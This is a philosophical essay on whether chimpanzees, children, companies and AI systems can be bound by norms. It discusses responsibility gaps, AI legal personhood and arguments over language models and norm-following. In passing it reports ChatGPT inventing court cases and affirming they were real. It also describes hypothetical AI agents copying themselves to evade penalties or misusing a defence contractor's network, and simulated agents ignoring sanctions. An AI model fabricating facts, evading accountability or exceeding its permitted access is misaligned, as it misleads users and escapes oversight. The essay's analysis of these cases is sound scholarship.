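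The treatment of infants is a better candidate for a chimpanzee norm. Adults let infants climb on them and steal their food, but would respond aggressively to a juvenile that did the same. When an adult male attacks an infant, even unrelated females scream, bark and try to intervene. When Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues showed captive chimpanzees videos of chimpanzees they didn't know, the captives looked longer at the killing of an infant than at hunting or dominance displays. However, Monsó and Moore, in *Normative expectations in Human and Non-Human Animals*, point out that only one of the captives showed any sign of emotion. The chimpanzees may have looked longer because the event was unusual. Andrews herself reports only five infanticides in forty years in one community at Gombe, in Tanzania.

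Chimpanzees also break up fights, which Andrews counts as third-party punishment. But *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* defines this "policing" as impartial. It distinguishes policing from punishment because the arbitrator does not direct aggression at either side. According to *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, arbitrators mainly benefit themselves by calming a situation that could harm them. A parent who separates two quarrelling children to get some quiet may likewise have no view about who broke a rule.

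The most suggestive case is an anecdote from Arnhem Zoo, where no chimpanzee was fed until all of them had come indoors. One evening two adolescent females refused to come in. The keepers housed them separately overnight to protect them, but the rest of the colony chased and bit them the next morning. Danón suggests that the colony may have had what she calls a "robust ought-thought", a general thought that everyone ought to come in on time, and compared the females' conduct with it. Such a thought can concern past, future or imagined conduct, unlike Ginsborg's primitive sense that a present response fits. It doesn't require anyone to examine their own motives. As Danón acknowledges, there are simpler explanations. The hungry chimpanzees may have come to see the two as troublemakers that night and attacked them when they next met. The rest of the colony had also been harmed themselves, because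 they missed their usual supper time.

### Newcomers who copy

Other evidence comes from animals that adopt the habits of a new group. Researchers trained groups of vervet monkeys to prefer corn dyed either pink or blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that infants acquired their group's preference, and that monkeys that moved into a group with the opposite preference switched to its colour, although both colours were available. The monkeys that switched resemble a traveller who adopts the local table manners.

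A vervet monkey that adopts the local preference for food of one colour resembles a traveller who eats where the locals eat because they probably know which food is good. Psychologists call this informational conformity, as opposed to normative conformity, which depends on social pressure. A monkey that copies the majority can benefit from what the majority has learned without any sense that eating food of the other colour is forbidden. To show that the vervets had a norm, one would need evidence that residents treated newcomers differently if they kept their old preference.

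A study of two female chimpanzees comes closer to supplying this. Keepers introduced them to a zoo group whose females had an awkward style of walking, the "cross-arm walk", which slowed them down. One newcomer soon adopted it and the other did not. Some time later, the one that had adopted it seemed better integrated into the group. She can hardly have copied such a slow walk to get around better. Perhaps the others rewarded her for it, or perhaps she was more sociable, and so both copied her companions more and made friends sooner. A comparison of two animals cannot distinguish these explanations.

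Wild chimpanzees also conform. In the Taï Forest, females that joined a new community gave up wooden hammers, which were easy to find, and used stone ones as the residents did, although stone worked no better for cracking nuts. Even fruit flies conform in some ways. Monsó and Moore cite an experiment in which female flies watched others mate and then preferred males of the same colour, a preference that could spread and become a local tradition. So conformity is weak evidence of a norm unless something shows that the animals treat departures as wrong.

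### Five models of norm psychology

Psychologists and philosophers have several explanations of how individuals come to follow norms. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people have an innate system for acquiring the norms around them. It stores the norms as rules and motivates people to keep them and enforce them on others. Supporters of this idea usually think only humans have the system, but the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argues that other great apes might share it.

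Andrews's "naïve normativity" requires that an individual be able to identify agents, distinguish its own group from others, learn the group's traditions from its members, and respond to conduct as appropriate or inappropriate. It does not require stored rules or, unlike Bicchieri's account, beliefs about other people's beliefs. For Andrews, stepping back when a stranger comes too near is enough to count as a response to inappropriate conduct. This fourth condition, responding to conduct as appropriate or inappropriate, is the most important to her account, and it has the weakest evidence in chimpanzees. Andrews answers the objection that a chimpanzee may just dislike what another does by saying that chimpanzees also feel empathy. But an animal can care about a companion without disapproving of a breach of a norm, as when a rat frees a companion from water.

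The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that people learn norms through the same general processes they use to learn other things. As Monsó and Moore summarise the theory, people first learn to act in ways that win approval (compliance) and to reward or protest against what others do (enforcement). They then learn to discuss conduct in normative language (commentary). Defenders of an innate system can reply that by the age of three to five, children distinguish rules that prescribe from rules that merely describe. But adults have been correcting children for years by then, so children could have learned the distinction. The differences between the eight societies don't settle the question either, since an innate system would also have to learn local rules.

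Monsó and Moore ask Heyes which of her three elements a creature must have to count as normative. If simple compliance is enough, fruit flies may count, but if commentary is necessary, the theory excludes animals by definition. They also ask how anyone gets from "I do not like your behaviour" to "Your behaviour is inappropriate", since the second appeals to more than the speaker's feelings. The two statements differ in much the same way as the children's imperative and normative protests.

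Jordan Theriault and colleagues argue that the brain works to reduce errors in its predictions, and that one way to make other people predictable is to do what they expect. People therefore feel an inclination to conform to others' expectations, which Theriault and colleagues call a "sense of should". This could explain why surprising people is uncomfortable even when nobody threatens a penalty. However, the account doesn't distinguish what people predict from what they demand. A man who is always late for meetings surprises his colleagues when he arrives on time, but he doesn't break a norm.

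Jonathan Birch traces normative thought to toolmaking. A skilled toolmaker has a model of the result she wants and can see that a blow was wrong because it took the stone further from that model. Birch suggests that our ancestors first evaluated their work in this way and later applied the same ability to social conduct. He thinks this kind of skill arose only in the human lineage. Westra and Andrews, along with Danón, reply that chimpanzees select suitable sticks and probes when they fish for termites. Whoever is right, Birch needs the later step to explain social norms, because a toolmaker who spoils a stone fails by the standard of her own goal, but others may have no complaint against her.

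| Model | What an individual must have | Must it examine its motives? | Must it recognise groups or roles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate norm system | Stored rules about conduct | No | Only for rules that mention them |
| Naïve normativity | A sense of what fits the group's ways | No | Groups, but not roles |
| General learning | Learned responses to approval and disapproval | No | No |
| Sense of should | Predictions of what others expect | No | No |
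| Toolmaking | A model of the correct result | No | Not for making tools |

### Is third-party punishment necessary?

Riedl and colleagues treat third-party punishment as part of what a social norm is. Others hold only that it is the one adequate kind of behavioural evidence for a norm. A victim who retaliates may just be angry about the loss, whereas a bystander who has lost nothing seems to be reacting to the breach of the norm.

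This is a good reason to study bystanders, but not to insist that they punish. The observers in the eight societies corrected the player, pointed and shook their heads. They mentioned punishment or reported the player to the experimenter too rarely for the researchers to analyse these responses statistically. If three-year-olds show that they have norms by saying "It does not go like this", it is unfair to conclude that chimpanzees have none because they don't take away a thief's food. A fairer comparison would look for milder responses in both species, though nobody has yet found clear ones in chimpanzees.

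People who follow a norm don't always enforce it. Rakoczy and colleagues found that children who had been reluctant to correct Max's practical mistakes in a warm-up, such as forgetting a tool he needed, also protested less during the games. They suggest that some of these children noticed the breach but were too shy to object. Adults also vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people punish on behalf of strangers less readily than earlier experiments suggested, and that such punishment differs between cultures.

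Behaviour that looks like third-party punishment can also be poor evidence of a norm. *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* reports that rats raised under one set of conditions confronted mice that they had seen attack other mice. The paper compares its method to an experiment in which eight-month-old infants could make a stone fall on an aggressive cartoon square by looking at the square, but few people would conclude that the infants were enforcing a rule.

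In another experiment, chimpanzees opened a heavy door to watch the beating of a person who had earlier behaved badly. Andrews writes that this person had teased someone else, but *Human and nonhuman norms*, which she co-wrote, describes the bad behaviour as directed at the chimpanzees themselves. If the second description is right, the chimpanzees may have been enjoying revenge.

### Whether animal normativity is a theory

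Sánchez (2024) argues in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition* that the claim that animals have norms is not yet a proper scientific theory. If the claim is only about behaviour, we can infer little about minds from it, since bees and taxi drivers, for example, both find their way around but by different means. If the claim is about a mental capacity, its defenders should test it against rivals such as self-interest, explain what problem in the animals' lives the capacity evolved to solve, and derive predictions from the claim.

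His best objection is that Andrews takes her evidence for each ability from a different behaviour. She finds signs of group membership in border patrols, social learning in tool use, and responses to inappropriate conduct in the defence of infants. These behaviours may be unrelated, and a norm-follower needs all the abilities to work together in a single case. The Taï females come close, because they joined a group, learned its practice from its members and conformed, but we lack evidence that the residents minded which hammer the newcomers used.

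Sánchez is less fair when he says that defenders ignore the failed punishment experiments, since Andrews discusses them and offers other explanations. She also proposes research, such as following animals that break a suspected norm to see whether the others shun them. Danón suggests looking for apes that can use a map to learn where things *ought* to go, not only where they are. These studies would make the claim testable, but so far they are mostly plans.

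### Which capacities the experiments can separate

Reflective self-consciousness looks the most dispensable of the capacities that philosophers have proposed as requirements. Danón cites the psychologist Josef Perner's view that children cannot think about representations as representations until they are three or even four. If so, many of the children who corrected Max were at best only starting to be able to think about their own motives as motives, which they would have to do before they could judge them. A Kantian could reply that the rules of daxing had no real authority over these children. But the children at the tea party gave up what they wanted because of what the group does, and nothing suggests they first asked whether the practice deserved to be followed.

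The experiments provide much less evidence about the simpler ability to notice one's own mistakes. The children judged a puppet or another child, and a person can notice somebody else spilling sugar without realising that she is spilling it too. To test this ability, researchers could let a child discover alone that she had been playing wrongly, and see whether she went back and corrected her move.

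Like the funeral guest, the children didn't need to understand a norm's social function. Nobody told them what daxing was for, and it had no purpose. Andrews gives a real adult example, a Mapuche man who told the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that he mixed wood ash into his corn because it was the custom. He didn't know that the ash releases niacin, which prevents a fatal disease.

The three-year-olds could, however, already do something like recognising roles. They let Max build with the blocks when he had said he wasn't playing, and corrected him when he had joined the game. In a 2012 study by Schmidt and colleagues, children of this age enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, but objected to moral violations by anyone. So at the age when children clearly enforce rules, they also keep track of whom the rules apply to. The two abilities may depend on each other or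 merely develop at about the same time. To find out which, researchers could look for a child or an ape that has one without the other, for instance by changing who is "it" halfway through a game of tag.

None of these experiments tests whether intentionality is necessary. Toddlers, vervets and chimpanzees all presumably perceive their surroundings and want things, so researchers cannot compare them with similar creatures that don't.

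## Being held to a norm by others: companies, legal persons and machines

A company has no body and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings, but it can owe money, break contracts and commit crimes. Perhaps it is a norm-bearer simply because a community treats it as one. On this view, whether a toddler or a chimpanzee is a norm-bearer also depends on how others treat it, not on what kind of mind it has. A community could then make a machine a norm-bearer by treating it as one.

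### The ferry company

The passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was very sloppy about safety, but no court held anyone as responsible as the harm seemed to warrant. List, who takes the example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, calls this shortfall a responsibility gap. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap.

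A gap doesn't show that there is something to fill it. As List points out, a hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and the hurricane is still not to blame. He therefore proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

1. The entity can judge what is right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and respond appropriately to its judgements.
2. It has the information it needs to make these judgements, or reasonable access to it.
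3. It has control over which option it chooses.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions. Its compliance department might warn the board that the timetable leaves crews no time for safety checks, and the board might change it. A passenger could also write to the company to say the timetable is reckless, and receive a reply that defends it or admits the fault. Pettit calls entities that people can engage with in this way "conversable".

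Consciousness is not among the conditions. List thinks an entity needs consciousness to matter for its own sake, but not to be responsible. He sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't meet the conditions too. Engineers could program moral constraints into it, which would make its behaviour easier to check in advance, or train it on examples of good decisions, which might bring it closer to human judgement. In 2021 he thought existing systems fell well short. He wanted regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, were fit to be held responsible.

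List's position is therefore only partly about how others treat an entity. He does not require experience, but he does require the ability to judge what one ought to do.

### Ships, rivers and ownerless software

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer on entities for practical reasons. They think a society can confer some of these without the others. Ownership can be divided in the same way, since a tenant can farm a field without being entitled to sell it. A society could let an AI system make contracts, and penalise it for breaking them, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

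Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law allows claimants to sue the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can sell it to pay the claimants. Leibo and colleagues imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its funds or shut down its software.

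Other bundles consist mostly of rights. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the local Māori people, who regard it as an ancestor, have a duty to care for it. In their legal thought, the river has already done its part by sustaining them.

The law does not yet treat AI systems in either way. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), they are property under current law, with no duties or direct liability. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses an intermediate proposal, "legal actorship without legal personhood", which would give AI agents duties but no corresponding rights. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a rival scheme in which every obligation belongs to an existing legal person. An agent without a clear owner could not register, and one that lost its owner would lose its credentials and be refused wherever the scheme applied. This would reduce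 the problem of ownerless programs, but only where people enforced the scheme.

The ship is a doubtful model for a system bound by norms. When a court arrests a ship for ramming a pier, it holds the ship to a norm, much as medieval courts did with rats, but the norm guides only the people who own and sail the ship. Leibo and colleagues would probably reply that there is no further fact about whether the norm "really" binds the ship, only whether it is useful to say so. But arresting ships prevents accidents only because owners don't want to lose them. Seizing the ownerless program's funds might compensate the victims, but with no owner to deter, the threat of seizure would make the program more careful only if the program itself could take account of the threat. A system's capacities therefore matter most in the case of the ownerless program, which is supposed to show that we can ignore them.

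### Whether the law has to track "real" agency

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that legal responsibility is a social construct that the law can assign to anything. Until 1957, for instance, married women in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without their husbands' consent. The law did not treat them as agents, although they plainly were.

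Waltermann argues that the view that the law *should* recognise only real agents relies on an unreliable picture of human beings as rational creatures who know why they act. In one experiment she cites, participants compared a man and a woman applying to be police chief, one described as streetwise and the other as well educated. They rated the man as better qualified whichever description he had, and believed that the job required his particular strength. In another, magnetic stimulation of the brain determined which finger people moved, but they believed they had chosen it.

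These findings count against requiring accurate self-knowledge, and so against some versions of the Kantian view. They are much weaker evidence that people can't respond to norms. Someone who learns that he has favoured male candidates can decide on the criteria before he reads the next applications. The Dutch example also supports a connection between status and capacity, because an obvious objection to the old law is that married women were able to manage their own affairs. Waltermann leaves room for such objections. She wants an argument about what the law should do, and denies only that an appeal to "real" agency settles that question.

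She also discusses the worry that companies would avoid liability by blaming their machines. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a careless doctor makes the injury worse, the law can hold both liable. It could likewise hold both an AI system and the company that uses it liable.

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) propose setting aside the question of whether machines are moral agents, because they think the debate has become confused and gives little practical guidance. They think philosophers should instead ask how far to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. For example, a hospital might require a diagnostic program to explain its part in a patient's death, but not let a surgeon put all the blame on it.

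This is a sensible way to divide the problem, since holding something to a norm can involve demanding an explanation, claiming damages or expecting an apology, and a machine might be suited to only some of these. But questions about capacities remain. The program's explanation would be useless to the hospital if it had no connection with how the program reached its diagnosis. Behdadi and Munthe allow such considerations back in as reasons for or against including a machine. They also warn of a "demarcation problem": a criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some human beings who belong in the practice, and one that includes all these people may let in machines that don't belong.

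### Punishing something that doesn't mind

A common objection to holding machines responsible is that punishment would mean nothing to them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that punishment matters to people because it can seriously affect their interests and relationships. Nobody can make a machine suffer in this way, so responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that build and use it. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls the problem "sanction incapacity" and considers accountability incomplete if whoever or whatever is held accountable cannot understand, experience or internalise the consequences.

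Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that a sanction can work by getting in the way of a goal, whether or not it hurts. They propose "A-corps", companies owned by humans but run by AI systems. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Whatever the AI systems were trying to achieve, they would need money and computing power, so they would have a reason to avoid fines.

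Suppose an A-corp could save $1 million by ignoring a safety rule, with a 30 per cent chance of being caught. A fine of $4 million would cost it 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million on average, so it would do better to comply. If the fine were $3 million, the average cost would be $900,000, and it would do better to break the rule. The system can respond to sanctions without feeling anything, but so far, like Holmes's bad man, it considers only the penalty for breaking the rule.

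The fine also has to reach the right system. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems, and one of them decides to use a defence contractor's network. Penalising the wrong copy would not deter the one responsible. Leibo and colleagues add that an agent might escape a penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, as some business owners abandon an indebted company and start another. Deterring a machine therefore depends more on its having a lasting identity and something to lose than on its having feelings.

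Some evidence suggests that sanctions can fail. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town whose inhabitants were AI agents based on Grok, a family of language models. Agents could report crimes, and offenders received sanctions. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the sanctioned agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Agents committed fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs when a signed record of every action was available as proof, so the threat of sanctions may have affected some of the other agents. But the study used only one model, and the main offender's prompt had encouraged its behaviour, much as a person under orders to cause trouble might also ignore penalties.

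The objection also fails to distinguish indifference to penalties from indifference to the rule itself. A dying man with no money may have nothing to fear from a court, but the law still binds him, and he can understand what it requires and comply. If a machine could also understand a rule and comply with it but was indifferent to fines, fining it would be pointless, but the rule could still bind it.

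### Whose minds a company uses

Another objection to comparing machines with companies is that a machine has no people in it to understand a complaint. A company can answer a complaint because its employees read and understand it. Waltermann describes a view on which companies are only "derived" agents, whose agency comes from the people in them.

List replies that it matters whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, not how it does so. He also notes that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. For example, a ferry company might have a policy of installing warning lights if the doors are sometimes left open, lights would prevent this, and the cost is reasonable. Three directors vote on each question, and the company follows the majority.

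| | Doors left open? | Would lights help? | Cost reasonable? | Install lights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brook | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each director thinks one of the conditions isn't met, and so concludes that the policy doesn't require lights. The company is still committed to installing them, and criticising it for failing to do so is not just criticising the directors' opinions. But the company's judgement depends on people who know what a reasonable cost is. If the directors had tossed coins, the table could look the same, but it would be odd to say that the company had judged anything.

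Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, extends List and Pettit's account of group agents to artificial agents, and admits that this is the hardest part. She suggests that machines might learn to make normative judgements by observing people, and that meanwhile we can interpret their behaviour as if they reasoned about norms. The second suggestion is too permissive, since by her own account we can describe even a thermostat as if it were rational. List accepts that a machine would need another mechanism to do what a company's members do. Companies show that a norm-bearer needn't be a single conscious individual, but they don't show that norms can bind a system in which nothing understands them.

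### Something that can answer a demand

Leibo and colleagues require a person to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. They also hold that a community's recognition of a person depends on that person's adherence to norms. A ship or a river cannot meet these requirements alone. A ship has a name and a court can seize it, but the court can communicate with it only through people, such as the crew who read the writ.

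Some members of a community must also be able to follow and apply norms before the community can make anything else answerable. A court can make a ship answerable, but ships alone could not confer that status on anything, because no ship can treat another's conduct as wrong.

Suppose the post office gives the delivery cart a registration number and a deposit of $500, and pays $5 from the deposit to anyone the cart pushes past. Leibo and colleagues suggest something similar for AI agents, modelled on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business and that limited the owner's liability. Customers can now identify the cart and penalise it. But if the payments don't affect its steering, the cart will keep pushing past people, and the deposit will run out after a hundred of them. The arrangement compensates customers and may make the cart's operators more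 careful, but it doesn't give the cart any way to follow the rule.

For a customer's complaint to influence the cart itself, the cart would have to distinguish the complaint from other noise, connect it with what it had just done, and act differently next time. To do that, it would have to represent the queue and its own conduct, but it wouldn't need experience or the ability to question its motives. It would also have to treat the complaint "there's a queue" differently from a bump against the wall, or it would be responding to the complaint only as an obstacle to avoid.

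## Arguments over whether language models can follow norms

When a customer tells a post office's chatbot that it quoted the wrong postage, the chatbot usually apologizes and gives a new price, much as a clerk would. A delivery cart cannot respond to correction in this way. Several philosophers nevertheless argue that language models cannot follow norms, often because of how engineers make them.

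Engineers first train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model learns to make "Paris" very probable. Then they adjust it using feedback. In a standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The engineers then change the language model so that its own answers score well. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the quantity that this last stage tries to make as large as possible on average, which in simplified form is

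reward − β × drift.

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from what they were before this stage, and β sets how much drift counts. The reward is a single number that has to combine accuracy, politeness, safety and whatever else the raters care about. When the finished model answers a customer, it calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks a token, often with some randomness, and the process repeats.

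### Boundaries and the power to halt

According to Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, no system that works by maximising reward can be norm-responsive, by which Sarma means governed by norms and not merely assessed by them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A norm can govern a system only if the system treats some boundaries as fixed, so that no benefit elsewhere makes it acceptable to cross them.
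2. The system must also be able to halt when it is about to cross such a boundary, even if going on has the best expected result.
3. Training by reward puts all values on one scale and produces a system that does nothing but maximise on that scale.
4. Such a system will trade any boundary for enough of something else, and it can switch to a better option but never simply halt.
5. Therefore norms cannot govern it.

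For example, if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma thinks this explains why models flatter people and invent facts. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that didn't exist. ChatGPT had made them up and, when the lawyers asked, said they were real. In Sarma's view, ChatGPT had not malfunctioned, because its training rewarded confident, helpful answers of this kind.

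The second premise rests on a regress argument. If a system checked itself by reasoning, a fault in its reasoning could also spoil the check, so the check would itself need checking, and so on. Sarma concludes that the alarm must work without inference, the way pain makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove.

The first premise is too strong for most norms. If a man with a badly cut hand runs into the post office and goes straight to the counter for a bandage, the norm of queuing gives way but is still a norm. Perhaps a few norms, such as the one against torture, never give way. With the others, it matters that the person recognises the breach. The man knows he is going ahead of people who were there before him, and might apologise for it. A system could recognise a breach in this way and still trade the norm off against other things.

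The third premise confuses how engineers produce a system with what the system does when it runs. Suppose a manufacturer scores a hundred fuse designs on one scale that combines price, size and safety, and makes the design with the highest score. When the current surges, the fuse melts without weighing safety against price. Training on a single scale could likewise produce a model that refuses certain requests whatever else is at stake. The finished model normally answers customers without using the reward model. Training might still have produced a model that aims at high scores, but researchers would have to discover that about the particular model, because it doesn't follow from the mathematics of training.

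Human beings are also products of selection and reward. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and parents praise and scold their children into good manners. Sarma replies that evolution built mechanisms that now run by their own logic without calculating fitness, including those in the prefrontal cortex that can override an impulse. This is a good reply, but it applies equally well to a trained network. Sarma's own reasoning also counts against insisting that the network must still be maximising something at each step. Sarma dismisses the similar claim that all human behaviour minimises a quantity called free energy, on the grounds that the language of optimisation can redescribe anything.

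The failures Sarma cites are weaker evidence than they seem. The lawyers in *Mata* didn't halt either, even though the norm against citing cases one hasn't checked bound them. Sarma also treats "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses, as a sign that the model had only a strong preference and no real boundary. But if a con artist talks a bank clerk into opening the safe, we don't conclude that the clerk was never following the bank's rules.

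Sarma holds that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary for being governed by norms. Suppose the cart has a rubber bumper that cuts the motor on contact. The bumper responds to a boundary and halts the cart regardless of any benefit of going on, but the cart isn't following a norm against running into people. Sarma would answer that the alarm has to detect a *normative* mismatch. Then the system must recognise violations, which often takes inference. A lawyer, for example, has to look up a citation to find out that it is fictitious, whereas she can feel that a stove is hot.

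Sarma sets consciousness aside and argues that these systems lack something closest to the weak form of self-consciousness, the ability to notice that one is breaking a norm. The claim covers every system that only maximises, however large or advanced, but leaves other designs open. Memory and longer tasks would therefore not change Sarma's verdict, but extra components might. Present-day agents often run inside software that blocks certain actions or stops the task, which Sarma regards as outside management of an instrument. Yet in Sarma's account of human beings, one part of the brain also overrides another, so it is unclear why a model and its monitor couldn't together form a norm-responsive system. Elsewhere Sarma treats this as an open question about particular designs, which is more reasonable than the paper's claim that "no variant escapes".

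### Commitment and entitlement

In Brandom's terms, a woman who tells a stranger that the post office closes at five has undertaken a commitment. She is entitled to the claim if, for instance, she has read the sign on the door. The stranger may rely on what she said and pass it on. If he finds the door locked at half past four, he can ask her why she said it.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that language models have neither commitments nor entitlements:

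1. To assert something is to undertake a commitment that others can challenge and that one may have to justify or withdraw.
2. Only a participant in a practice of holding one another to such commitments can undertake one.
3. Training gives a model regularities about which words follow which, and feedback merely recalibrates them.
4. So a model conforms to patterns of good inference but undertakes no commitments.

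On this view, a chatbot that writes "The post office closes at five" only simulates an assertion. Sambrotta also denies that the chatbot speaks for someone else, as a press officer does, because there is usually no identifiable person behind its words. That may be true of a general-purpose chatbot, but if an airline's booking assistant tells a passenger that her ticket is refundable, she knows to hold the airline to that.

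*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses the same pair of concepts to explain how overconfident text can cause harm. If a model describes an effect as large and the evidence as settled, without support for either claim, readers may use both as premises for further reasoning. The mistake then spreads through their conclusions, while the model is never held to account for it.

The third premise of Sambrotta's argument gives little support to the conclusion. In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) followed Wittgenstein in arguing that whether someone follows a rule doesn't depend on what is inside their head. If so, finding only statistics inside a model cannot show that it isn't following a rule. A neuroscientist wouldn't find commitments among a clerk's neurons either. Sambrotta identified a different obstacle in the 2023 paper. People learn rules by having their mistakes sanctioned,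 and present machines cannot appreciate a punishment as a punishment. Sambrotta allowed that future machines might, and also limits the 2026 argument to current models.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives another argument that models lack commitments. It holds that commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states, so the missing capacities would be intentionality and experience. On this view, participating in norms differs from being used within practices that people govern by norms. But the paper draws on Brandom, who explains belief in terms of commitments, so someone who accepts his view can't also require a system to have beliefs before it can have commitments.

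Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, avoids this difficulty by treating a commitment as a position in a practice rather than an ability. It is like being a creditor, since no brain scan or intelligence test could reveal whether someone is owed money. Some studies have found that models can predict their own behaviour or report on their internal states, though unreliably. Fenoglio considers these findings irrelevant, because a system can model itself without anyone being able to hold it to what it says. When a person uses a language model, only the person judges whether the output is correct, and only people answer for the consequences. Fenoglio thinks more capable models would not change this, but leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine a position of its own.

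Fenoglio thinks language models lack something other than the three proposed capacities, and that engineers couldn't supply it. This makes the theory more consistent than Sambrotta's, but less informative about which systems a norm can guide. The post office gave the cart a sort of position by assigning it a registration number and a deposit, but the cart still had no way to follow the rule of the queue. People are also no longer the only ones who judge what is correct, since one AI agent may write a program and another may reject it for breaking the project's rules. Fenoglio could reply that people still answer for the finished program, which is usually true, but this concerns who is held to norms rather than who applies them.

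### Feedback as a sanction

Arai and Tsugawa use the same theory of Brandom's but reach a more favourable conclusion. They count a low rating as one of the sanctions on which Brandom bases norms, since raters treat the answer as incorrect and training changes the model accordingly. They conclude that people and models therefore share a practice that determines what a model ought to say. They extend the argument to training in which one model rates another's answers and no person takes part.

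But raters can be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa themselves point out that if people consistently gave poor ratings to ethical answers, the model would probably start giving unethical ones. If correctness depends on the ratings, it is hard to say why those answers would be wrong. Flattery would also be correct wherever raters preferred it. Kibble made a similar point about punishment.

Arai and Tsugawa suggest combining Brandom's theory with Hart's distinction between the internal and external points of view, so that what looks like a disposition from outside a practice is a norm for those inside it. This helps only if the model is inside the practice. Brandom requires participants to use concepts in reasoning, and Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that whether models really do this needs further investigation.

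Sambrotta agrees with Arai and Tsugawa about what happens during training, and their dispute is about whether a rater treats the model as answerable. Typically a rater reads two answers and marks the better one, without addressing the model that wrote them. This resembles how the engineers adjusted the cart until it kept its place in line. By contrast, a father who corrects his daughter's use of "green" is talking to her and expects her to correct other people one day. A customer who writes to a chatbot "You told me yesterday that I would get a refund" is also addressing it and wants an explanation. If people hold models to norms at all, they probably do so when using them rather than when training them.

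The favourable reading concerns models that only handle text. Arai and Tsugawa think these models have contact with the world only through the people who supply the text and ratings, but they don't see this as an obstacle to meaning or correctness. They therefore require less intentionality than most of the other writers. Their account is less accurate for models that use tools. When an agent looks up a train or runs a program, no rater chooses the result, so what the agent said beforehand can turn out to be false regardless of what anyone prefers.

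### Chatbots and the use theory of meaning

In *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, Janović and Babič (2026) ask whether a chatbot follows the rules for using words. They rely mainly on the philosopher Paul Horwich, who holds that a word gets its meaning from a regularity in its use. Roughly, speakers tend to accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances, and an idealised law could describe this tendency without using the word "ought".

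They distinguish explicit, implicit and apparent rule-following. A system follows a rule explicitly when it knows the rule and applies it, and implicitly when it follows the rule without knowing that it does. In apparent rule-following, it only behaves as if it followed the rule, as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity. Chatbots don't follow the rules of language explicitly, but neither do people most of the time, so the open question is whether chatbots follow them implicitly.

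Horwich holds that a speaker follows a norm only if an idealised law of use governs what the speaker does. A model that has learned from a vast range of sentences seems to meet this condition. Horwich also considered requiring that speakers sometimes correct themselves by acting against their first inclination, though he doubted that this was necessary. Janović and Babič think chatbots do badly on this second condition, because they revise an answer only when prompted. Chatbots also lack senses and limbs, so they can't say "red" in response to seeing a red surface, or pass the salt when asked. Janović and Babič therefore reach no firm verdict, but they expect that robots with sensors would make it harder to deny that machines understand language.

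Critics say language models lack contact with the world, which many philosophers think intentionality requires, and the ability to notice their own mistakes. Both are limits of particular designs, and current agents have partly overcome them. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and rewrite the faulty line without being told to. Many models accept images, and the claim that chatbots cannot handle irony or metaphor is out of date.

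An agent that repairs a crashing program is like a toolmaker who sees that a blow was wrong, because both are correcting a failure at their own task. It would be stronger evidence of norm-following if an agent noticed that its working program contained code the project's licence didn't allow, and removed it.

Even a chatbot that met both of Horwich's conditions might not be bound by any norm. His law describes an idealised regularity, and he suspects that there is no fact about whether conforming to it counts as following a rule. The theory may explain how a chatbot's words come to mean what other people's words mean, but not what would make a deviation a mistake, beyond the fact that speakers who deviate tend to communicate less well.

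### Norm-sensitivity and norm-responsibility

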